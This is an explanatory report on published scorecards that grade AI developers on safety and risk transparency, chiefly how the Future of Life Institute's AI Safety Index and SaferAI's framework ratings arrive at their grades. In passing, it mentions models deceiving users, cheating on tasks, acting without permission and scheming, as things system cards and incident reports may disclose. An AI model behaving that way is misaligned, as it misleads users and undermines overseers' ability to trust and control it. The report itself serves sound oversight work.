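# Scorecards that grade AI developers on transparency about model risks

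## What are these scorecards, and what do they grade?

An AI safety scorecard is a published comparison that grades or scores several AI developers on stated criteria. Since 2023, nonprofits, university researchers and one individual have published such scorecards, all of which judge companies largely by what the companies disclose about themselves and their models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came first with a C+. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

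The institute groups its indicators into six domains and grades each domain separately. An indicator is a single item, such as whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before a user types anything. Anthropic's overall grade of C+ is an average that includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The C+ therefore understates how well the company did on information sharing and overstates how well it did on preparedness. All nine companies did at least as well on information sharing as they did overall, and the three that failed overall each received a D or a D- in that domain.

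### The documents behind the grades

Most of the evidence for these grades comes from the companies under review. One source is the system card (or model card), which a developer publishes with a new model to report tests of its abilities, risks and behavior. System cards typically cover dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. They may also report misbehavior, which is model behavior the developer did not intend, such as deceiving users, cheating on tasks or acting without permission.

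A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify and manage severe risks from its models, including models it has not built yet. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company says it will need stronger safeguards. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Eight frameworks named conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

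What developers disclose about a model can fall short of what their safety frameworks promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the French nonprofit SaferAI point out that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. They also describe two sets of rules on frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although it is not yet clear exactly what counts as a violation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give their frameworks to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, but they can do this without making anything public.

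Developers also report incidents, in which something went wrong or someone misused a model. OpenAI, for example, regularly publishes accounts of malicious uses it has disrupted. Some information reaches the public only because a scorecard's publisher asked for it. The Future of Life Institute sent the nine companies it graded a questionnaire of 35 questions, 16 of them about policies for protecting whistleblowers. Five companies replied, and the institute published their answers in full.

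Outsiders depend on what developers disclose because there is so much they cannot observe themselves. Anyone with access to a released model can question it and record the answers, but almost nobody outside the company can see what a model did in tests before its release, how staff use unreleased models internally, or how well the company protects its model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) against theft. The Future of Life Institute left weight protection out of its index because companies rarely publish anything about it. Whistleblowers and journalists fill some gaps, but the institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Disclosure is whatever a developer makes public, and verification, a check by someone outside the company that the disclosure is true and complete, mostly has not happened.

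When a company publishes nothing about a risk, a grader who sees only public documents has trouble telling whether the company has neglected the risk or just doesn't talk about it. xAI received 0 out of 5 in SaferAI's first ratings. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that SaferAI's founder attributed the score to xAI having published barely anything about risk management.

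### Promises, practice, disclosure and behavior

A scorecard can grade a company's commitments, its practices, its disclosures, or the behavior of its models. For the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, a commitment might be a promise in the company's safety framework to test every new model for this ability. Practice is whether staff run the tests, and run them hard enough to find the ability if it is there. Disclosure is whether the company publishes the results, with enough of the method for others to judge them. Behavior is whether the released model refuses when a stranger asks for help, which a policy document can't establish.

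A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. It may test carefully and publish nothing, or publish a frank system card about a model that behaves badly. Promises are the least stable of these. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

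The AI Safety Index covers all four, mostly in separate domains. The safety frameworks domain covers promises, risk assessment covers tests that companies have already carried out, and information sharing covers disclosure. The current harms domain includes models' results on public safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run themselves. Some indicators don't fit their domains neatly. Under information sharing, reviewers also consider whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which is more a political position than a disclosure. One indicator under risk assessment concerns disclosure rather than practice, because it covers how openly a company describes its elicitation (its testers' effort to draw out everything a model can do).

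The other main scorecards are narrower:

- SaferAI's ratings, in their current form, grade promises: Stelling and colleagues scored the text of safety frameworks and nothing else.
- AI Lab Watch was the work of one man. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, described it as a list of actions that companies could take to improve safety, with an evaluation of how far each company had taken them. That is mainly practice, with a category for sharing information about risks.
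- The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades disclosure alone. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses.) Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored companies on what they reveal about everything from training data to the effects of their products, so model risk is only a part of it.

| Scorecard | Publisher | First and latest edition | What it grades | Who assigns the scores |
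|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | November 2024; July 2026 | Promises, practice, disclosure and model behavior | A panel of seven outside experts |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | October 2024; latest update July 2026 | Promises in safety frameworks (the first edition drew on all public documents) | SaferAI's own researchers, such as Stelling and colleagues |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | April 2024; new version May 2025, last update September 2025 | Mainly practice, with some disclosure | Stein-Perlman |
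| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers at Stanford and other universities | October 2023; December 2025 | Disclosure | The index's own team, in 2025 Wan and colleagues |

A company's rank can depend on what a scorecard grades. SaferAI's scoring of frameworks put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their exclusive focus on written commitments. They say Meta's framework is more explicit about how the company models risks and monitors a model after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorecards give credit for work that SaferAI ignores, such as published safety research and model cards.

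### Two one-off reviews

Two further studies scored companies once, each against a list that a government had drawn up. The earlier dates from the autumn of 2023. On October 27, shortly before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published 42 best practices for frontier developers (those building the most capable models), and on the same day six companies published their safety policies at its request. Fifteen researchers then compared the two. They gave 2 points where a policy met a practice, 1 where it perhaps did and 0 where it did not. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, reported 82% for Anthropic, 75% each for Google DeepMind and Microsoft, 74% for OpenAI, 58% for Amazon and 48% for Meta. (Stein-Perlman was one of the co-authors, half a year before he launched AI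 Lab Watch.)

The reviewers graded documents that the companies had written rather hastily. Anthropic lost most of its points in the section on data, where the reviewers thought it had misread a question about training data as one about user data. Microsoft lost most of its points for referring readers to a policy that OpenAI had not finished writing. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which suggested to the reviewers that the government had worded the practice too loosely.

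The later study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined whether companies had kept their promises. Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, covering areas such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence on each of the sixteen companies up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed about 76% of the time; the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

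That last figure shows how a scorecard meant to grade what companies do can end up grading what they disclose. Wang and colleagues accepted only information that a company had deliberately published, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and gave a point only if that information showed the company had kept its promise. A company with excellent but entirely secret security would therefore have scored 0%, as the researchers acknowledge, even though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. They defend the rule partly as a matter of fairness, because it leaves each company in control of its own score. The method could also give too much credit. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

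### What the publishers want

Several scorecard makers say they want to push AI companies to improve their practices. The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and that its index should counter this by making companies' practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues hoped to encourage a "race to the top". Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Chow that the ratings might push companies to improve their internal processes, and presented them as a stopgap until governments did such assessments themselves.

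Scorecards are meant to do more than shame companies. Stelling and colleagues note that once one company has committed to a measure, its rivals will find it harder to call that measure impractical. Detailed scores also give a company's staff a list of specific gaps to work on, and give regulators and investors something to consult.

Only one of the four main scorecards, the Stanford index, declares openness itself as its goal. Its first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), set out to improve transparency by encouraging developers to share more about how they build and deploy their models. The other three use openness mostly to see whether companies manage risk well. Stein-Perlman was the least attached to scores. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, his announcement of the rebuilt AI Lab Watch, he wrote that he did not feel great about the numbers and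 saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better than nothing.

The companies know that the publishers are not neutral about AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, a news report on the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its grading panel share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Mistral argues that businesses using these models can build in whatever safety controls they need.

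## How does the AI Safety Index arrive at a grade?

The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition, called Summer 2026, is the fourth. The institute's staff choose the companies and indicators and collect the evidence. Seven outside experts review the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain, and the institute averages those grades into a score. Anyone can check the averaging, but the result depends more on the choice of indicators and on the reviewers' judgment, which is much harder to check.

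### Companies and indicators

To choose companies, the institute looked at the April 11, 2026 rankings on Arena, a site where users vote on which model gave the better answer. It also considered whether each company was still investing in frontier systems, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, new in this edition, is the only European company. DeepSeek did not have a top-ten model at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing heavily.

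The nine companies face 37 indicators in six domains:

- **Risk Assessment (6 indicators)** covers the tests a company has run on its flagship model, the access it gave outside testers, and the bounties it pays people who find flaws.
- **Current Harms (9)** covers four public safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, serious incidents, and military use.
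- **Safety Frameworks (4)** covers how a company's published framework identifies, measures and reduces risks, and who in the company is responsible.
- **Existential Safety (4)** covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance & Accountability (4)** covers the company's legal structure and, in three of the four indicators, whistleblowing.
- **Information Sharing (10)** covers a wide mixture of disclosures, pledges and political positions.

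Thirty-five of these indicators come from the December 2025 edition. The two new ones, on serious incidents and military use, are in Current Harms.

The institute borrowed some of this material from other scorecards. Its four framework indicators follow SaferAI's, and SaferAI also gave the institute the evidence behind SaferAI's ratings. The Existential Safety domain used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. The institute's reviewers do their own scoring in both cases. Still, if the AI Safety Index and SaferAI agree about a company's framework, that is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both started from much the same material.

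### What the reviewers read

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent it to the reviewers that day in grading sheets. The sheets define each indicator, explain why it is included, and describe what each company has done, based mostly on the company's own documents.

The evidence in the sheet on dangerous-capability evaluations is uneven. Under biological and chemical risk, the entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists nine items, including a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions and a bounty for outsiders who can break the model's safeguards. The entry for xAI's Grok 4.1 lists five topics, such as spotting errors in laboratory protocols. For the DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral models, the institute wrote "Not Mentioned". Z.ai had published its model's score on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software (43.2%), but the institute noted that this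 was unrelated to risk assessment.

Reviewers see evidence about one flagship model per company, so the grades go out of date quickly. Anthropic's was Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's was GPT-5.5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, so both had announced newer models by the time the grades came out. The evidence sheets also don't always cover the same model. For DeepSeek, the risk assessment sheet covers V4, but the information sharing sheet covers the older V3.2.

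Each sheet also summarizes the relevant Chinese rules. Chinese developers work under binding national regulations and draft standards, while American developers have mostly made voluntary promises, and the institute did not want reviewers to mistake this legal difference for a difference in how careful the companies are. It also placed passages from the EU's Code of Practice and from laws in California, New York and Illinois next to the relevant indicators. Reviewers may use all this as background, but it does not determine what earns a given grade.

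The institute's survey fills some of the gaps. Staff emailed it to the companies on April 20, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Besides whistleblowing, it asks about outside testing before release, internal use of models, and safety practices, frameworks and teams. (The methodology counts 35 questions, but the introduction to the survey counts 34, which is what its four parts add up to.)

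Companies could skip any question. Google DeepMind and Z.ai both skipped the whistleblowing section, answering that nothing had changed since the previous year. Other answers were more useful, though some were unflattering. OpenAI, for example, answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, and the institute included this in the grading sheet. The institute cannot verify these answers or the contents of system cards.

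### How the reviewers grade

The seven reviewers are volunteers. Five are academics who work on machine learning or AI safety: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of Montreal, Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Robert Trager directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led advocacy group. Each reviewer grades only the domains that fit their expertise, so a domain grade may be the average of fewer than seven opinions.

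Each sheet ends with a scale that describes what every letter from A to F means in that domain. In Governance & Accountability, for example, a B means a company has defined roles and accountability measures with minor gaps, and an F means it has no credible accountability framework. The standards are absolute, so all nine companies could pass or all nine could fail.

Reviewers use their own judgment to turn the individual indicators into one of these letter grades. The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights, because it wants experts to emphasize what they consider most important. One reviewer might treat whistleblowing as decisive for a company's governance grade, while another might look mainly at who controls the board.

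This freedom affects the grades. None of DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud has published a safety framework. In the domain that grades safety frameworks, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- because reviewers gave them a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. The domain grade therefore isn't based only on frameworks. That may well be sensible, since a company with a safety team is probably in better shape than one without.

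The institute gathered evidence on military use for all nine companies, including xAI's commitment to deploy AI for military purposes "without ideological constraints". But it says reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, which still got the best grade in Current Harms, a B-. Under a points system, reviewers would at least have had to apply the indicator to every company.

The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping grades consistent. It keeps individual grades confidential and publishes averages along with unattributed remarks from reviewers. Confidentiality presumably makes it easier to be blunt about powerful companies, but outsiders can't tell whether a C came from reviewers who all chose a C or from reviewers split between Bs and Ds. The remarks suggest that reviewers sometimes differ. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai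 and Mistral, which all got an F, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

### From letters to a score

The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the US grade point average scale. An A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the overall score, whether it has four indicators or ten.

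| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing | **Overall score** | **Overall grade** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
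| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic's six domain letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Their average is 2.55, but its published overall score is 2.66.

The institute probably averages the unrounded domain scores and rounds each one down to get the letter it prints. A domain score of 2.65 would then appear as a C+, because a B- requires 2.7. The published method doesn't describe the rounding, but the scores support this inference well. For all nine companies, the published overall score is higher than the average of the printed letters, by between 0.06 (Google DeepMind) and 0.31 (Z.ai). If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, some of the published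 scores should be lower than that average.

The overall grades are also consistent with rounding down. Anthropic scored 2.66, 0.04 short of a B-, and got a C+. xAI scored 0.65, 0.05 short of a D-, and got an F. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, Alibaba Cloud scored 0.98 and got a D-, although a D begins at 1.0. Rounding down reproduces all seventeen overall grades in those two editions, while rounding to the nearest letter would get nine of them wrong.

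OpenAI's score of 2.28 is 0.02 short of a C+, so it earns a C. The institute's summary table and Axios both list a C, but the text of the institute's results chapter gives "C+, 2.28". The C is almost certainly the intended grade, since it matches the rule and the institute also marks OpenAI as having dropped a grade since December.

OpenAI's drop from a C+ to a C hardly means anything. Its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which happened to cross a grade boundary. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C. If three reviewers had each graded OpenAI one step higher in a single domain (a B instead of a B-, for example), that would have been roughly enough to restore its C+, even if all seven reviewers had graded that domain. The scores are a better guide than the letters, and differences of a few hundredths are best ignored.

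### What counts as information sharing

For someone who wants to know how open a company is about the risks of its models, Information Sharing looks like the grade to read. Its full title is "Information Sharing and Public Messaging", and the ten indicators cover rather more than openness:

| Indicator | What the institute found |
|---|---|
| System prompts | Anthropic publishes those for its website and apps; xAI has published many of its own, most recently in December 2025; the other seven publish none |
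| Behavior specification (a detailed account of how the company wants its models to behave) | Anthropic and OpenAI have one; Meta has promised one |
| Report to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary questionnaire on safety practices | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted one |
| EU Code of Practice | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter; Meta declined |
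| Seoul commitments of May 2024 | All signed except DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud |
| Answering the institute's survey | Five companies did |
| Endorsing the October 2025 superintelligence statement | Z.ai's chief executive signed; so did a few staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Reporting serious incidents and notifying governments | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published accounts of misuse; the institute found nothing from Mistral |
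| Openness about extreme risks | Anthropic's leaders warn about them often; Mistral's chief executive dismisses them |
| Engagement with AI safety regulation | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed an Illinois safety bill, SB 315; a trade association that includes Google and Meta opposed it |

Only two of these, on incidents and on extreme risks, come under the institute's heading of "Risks & Incidents". The first covers promises to tell governments, other companies or the public about such things as large-scale misuse, near misses and scheming by models, along with a company's record of doing so. (With no fixed weights, it is up to each reviewer whether reporting a model's misbehavior helps or hurts.)

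The indicator on extreme risks covers what a company and its leaders say in public. The Future of Life Institute quotes speeches, essays and interviews at length, and notes, for example, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of catastrophic outcomes at roughly 25%. The indicator leaves out model cards, technical papers and safety frameworks, which the Institute considers elsewhere. If a chief executive warned constantly about catastrophe while the company published very little about what its latest model did in testing, this indicator would not reflect the lack of disclosure.

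If reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight, each would count for a sixtieth of the overall score, and the two on risks and incidents would together count for about 3%. Reviewers can give them more weight, and some information about model risks counts under Risk Assessment instead. But none of the ten indicators measures whether a system card fully describes a model's tests.

The grading scale for information sharing also covers political advocacy. To fit the description of an A, a company must provide detailed and verifiable disclosures, cooperate fully with outside evaluations, and advocate stronger safety standards in public and in legislatures. A company that published everything about its models but lobbied against AI laws would not fit that description. Reviewers complained of a gap between what Google DeepMind's chief executive says about risk and how Google behaves in politics,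 and they criticized OpenAI's shifting positions on state laws, so the B- that each company got in this domain partly reflects its lobbying.

### The institute's own causes

The list also includes the superintelligence statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The institute describes the statement in its indicator definition as an open letter endorsed by a broad coalition of policymakers, faith leaders, researchers and others, but doesn't say who organized it.

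Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), a news report from October 22, 2025, named the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as the organizer of the superintelligence statement. The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also said that the institute had launched it. The grading sheets mention the connection a few pages after the definition, in an entry about Z.ai that refers to "the FLI's superintelligence statement".

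An obvious objection is that an advocacy group wrote a political demand and now grades companies partly on whether they agree with it. The group counts this as information sharing, although signing the demand discloses nothing about a company's models. A company could be entirely open about its models and still oppose a ban on superintelligence.

The same objection applies, less strongly, to other indicators. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey, though their answers do contain information. The institute also judges companies on their attitude to AI safety laws, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The panel isn't entirely separate from the institute's advocacy either, since Russell signed the superintelligence statement and Hardin quoted him defending it.

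The institute has a reasonable defense. It says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it leaves the grading to them. It publishes the evidence for each indicator, so anyone who thinks the statement is irrelevant can see who signed it and disregard it. Reviewers can disregard it too, since they set their own weights. The institute says it includes the statement because an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint in building the most powerful systems.

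Reviewers' freedom to ignore the statement is only partly reassuring, because outsiders can't see whether they used it. Signing appears to have done little for Z.ai, the only company whose chief executive signed. It got a D for information sharing, the same as xAI and Alibaba Cloud, where the institute found no signatories. Nobody in the corporate leadership signed at the three companies with the best grades in that domain.

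The indicator's largest possible effect is also fairly small. If reviewers weighed the ten indicators equally, the difference between an A and an F on one of them would change a company's overall score by 4.0 divided by 60, or about 0.07. That would not close any of the large gaps between companies, but it is more than OpenAI needed for a C+ or xAI needed for a D-. The institute could drop the indicator with almost no loss to the index, and companies would have one less reason to dismiss their grades.

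The institute's views affect the grades more through its choice of domains. It gives a sixth of the total to Existential Safety, a subject that, as it notes, leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address. Six of the nine companies got an F there, and none did better than a D+. Without that domain, and assuming that the institute rounds down as described above, Anthropic would score between about 2.85 and 2.93, for a B-. OpenAI would rise to a C+, while Google DeepMind would keep its C and Meta its D+. The domain therefore makes the grades harsher but has little effect on the order of the companies. Without it, only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are almost tied, might swap places.

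### Four editions

The index has grown from six companies to nine, and Anthropic has come first every time.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Highest grade | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 6 | 42 | Anthropic, C | Meta, F |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | Anthropic, C+ | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek, F |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | Anthropic, C+ (2.67) | Alibaba Cloud, D- (0.98) |
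| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) | Mistral, F (0.33) |

Anthropic's overall score barely changed between the last two editions, but its grade changed in every domain. The domain grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) show that Anthropic fell from a B to a C+ in Risk Assessment and from an A- to a B+ in Information Sharing. It rose by one step in each of the other four domains, and the changes cancelled out. Anthropic had already held the A- in Information Sharing at least one edition earlier. Bug's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, a Croatian article on what was evidently the July 2025 index, reported that Anthropic received an A- in both information sharing and governance.

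Other companies' scores changed by more than rounding could explain. Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek from 1.02 to 0.47, while Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32. xAI, which did not answer the survey for the July edition, scored lower in four domains, including Information Sharing, where it fell from a C to a D.

It is harder to say how much of this reflects what the companies did. The institute keeps most indicators the same so that readers can follow a company over time, and six of the seven reviewers had served before (Trager is the new one). But there is no fixed standard for turning evidence into grades, and reviewers may have become stricter. Of the eight companies in both editions, six got a lower grade in Risk Assessment and six got a lower grade in Information Sharing, although neither domain had gained or lost an indicator. The published averages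 are consistent both with most of the industry getting worse in these domains within seven months and with reviewers expecting more of companies whose models had become more dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute has not published a Winter 2026 edition, and its home page still lists the Summer 2026 edition. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous winter edition on December 2, 2025, so the next would be due around December 2026.

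## What do SaferAI's ratings measure?

SaferAI's researchers grade a company's safety framework by comparing it with how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They score how much of that practice the company has committed to in writing.

### Risk management borrowed from other industries

SaferAI started from the view that AI companies had overlooked the established discipline of risk management. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, its post about its first ratings, pointed out that the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not explicitly refer to the risk management literature, which other industries have refined for decades. None of the three companies had defined how much risk it would accept, estimated its risks even roughly in numbers, or described a systematic search for risks.

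SaferAI's researchers then wrote a framework for AI companies to follow, and Stelling and colleagues took their grading criteria from it. A company that followed the framework would start by setting a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Ideally, the tolerance includes both a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage.

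Nobody can measure that directly before a model's release, so the company chooses measurable substitutes. A key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a test of hacking ability, shows how dangerous the model has become. A key control indicator, such as how often attempts to bypass the safeguards succeed, shows how well the safeguards work. The company links the two in advance, for example by requiring that no more than 1% of bypass attempts succeed if the hacking score passes a certain level. If the company can't meet that requirement, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

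SaferAI grades frameworks on four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers how the company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones, and works out step by step how a model could cause harm (risk modeling).
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers the risk tolerance, the paired indicators, and the policy on pausing.
- **Risk treatment** covers security against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control over the model, and continued monitoring of all of these.
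- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, audits, oversight by the board, company culture and transparency.

### How a promise becomes a number

The four dimensions contain 65 criteria, each with a checklist of what the framework should include. The possible scores are 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A company gets 0% if it does not mention the item, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% only if its treatment is exemplary. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider".

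One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two others then checked every score for consistency between companies. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria and published quotations, reasons and suggested improvements for each of the 780 scores.

SaferAI combines the scores in layers of weighted averages. One criterion under risk treatment, for example, covers whether a company promises to share the results of its evaluations. Anthropic got 90% because it had committed to publishing summaries and to informing government bodies, its staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. This is how that 90% enters Anthropic's total:

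| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency of evaluation results | 85% of the weight on sharing results (90%), 15% on not interfering with outside evaluators' findings (0%) | 77% |
| Continuous monitoring | 40% on monitoring risk indicators (64%), 40% on monitoring control indicators (43%), 10% on transparency of results (77%), 10% on watching for new risks (5%) | 51% |
| Risk treatment | Half on continuous monitoring (51%), half on putting safeguards in place (32%) | 41% |
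| Total | A quarter each on identification (26%), analysis and evaluation (21%), treatment (41%) and governance (49%) | 34% |

(SaferAI rounds the results it prints but evidently carries unrounded figures forward, which is why 51% and 32% average out to 41%.)

After the averaging, Anthropic's 90% for sharing evaluation results adds about one percentage point to its total. If the company had not promised to share any results, it would have scored 33% instead of 34%.

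When a company can reach the same goal in different ways, SaferAI counts whichever way scores higher instead of taking a plain average. For example, strong outside verification that a company's security measures are sufficient can make up for weak descriptions of those measures.

### Three sets of results

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, used a scale from 0 to 5 and drew on all documents companies had made public. A score above 4 meant strong risk management, and every company scored far below that.

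The July 2025 edition switched to percentage scores and rated only companies' safety frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news report on that edition, described the edition as a review of the frameworks companies had published that year. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak".

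Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than they had in October 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind to take second place. SaferAI had stopped counting system cards and research papers in the meantime, so the lower scores don't show that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had become more careless. They could have lost points without changing anything they did.

In December 2025 SaferAI extended the ratings to all twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit. These are the scores in the revised version of the paper from 2026:

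| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | **Total** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | **34%** |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | **33%** |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | **24%** |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | **21%** |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | **20%** |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | **18%** |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | **18%** |
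| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | **16%** |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | **16%** |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | **11%** |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | **10%** |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | **8%** |

These percentages show how closely a company's written commitments match a standard that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, so Anthropic's score doesn't mean that it manages a third of its risks. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculated that a company copying the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 51%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what others have already put in writing.

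The shortfall varies between dimensions. In governance, a company that copied the best commitments would score 75%, while the median score is 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and AI companies could appoint them too. In risk analysis and evaluation, a company that copied everyone's best work would score only 28%, possibly because nobody yet knows how to do some of what SaferAI asks for.

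Some items were almost completely missing. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. None expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, and companies mostly described research they intended to do.

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The paper discloses in a footnote that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. This doesn't show that the researchers favored G42, since anyone can check the quotations behind its scores. But SaferAI presumably knew better than anyone what would score well on its own criteria.

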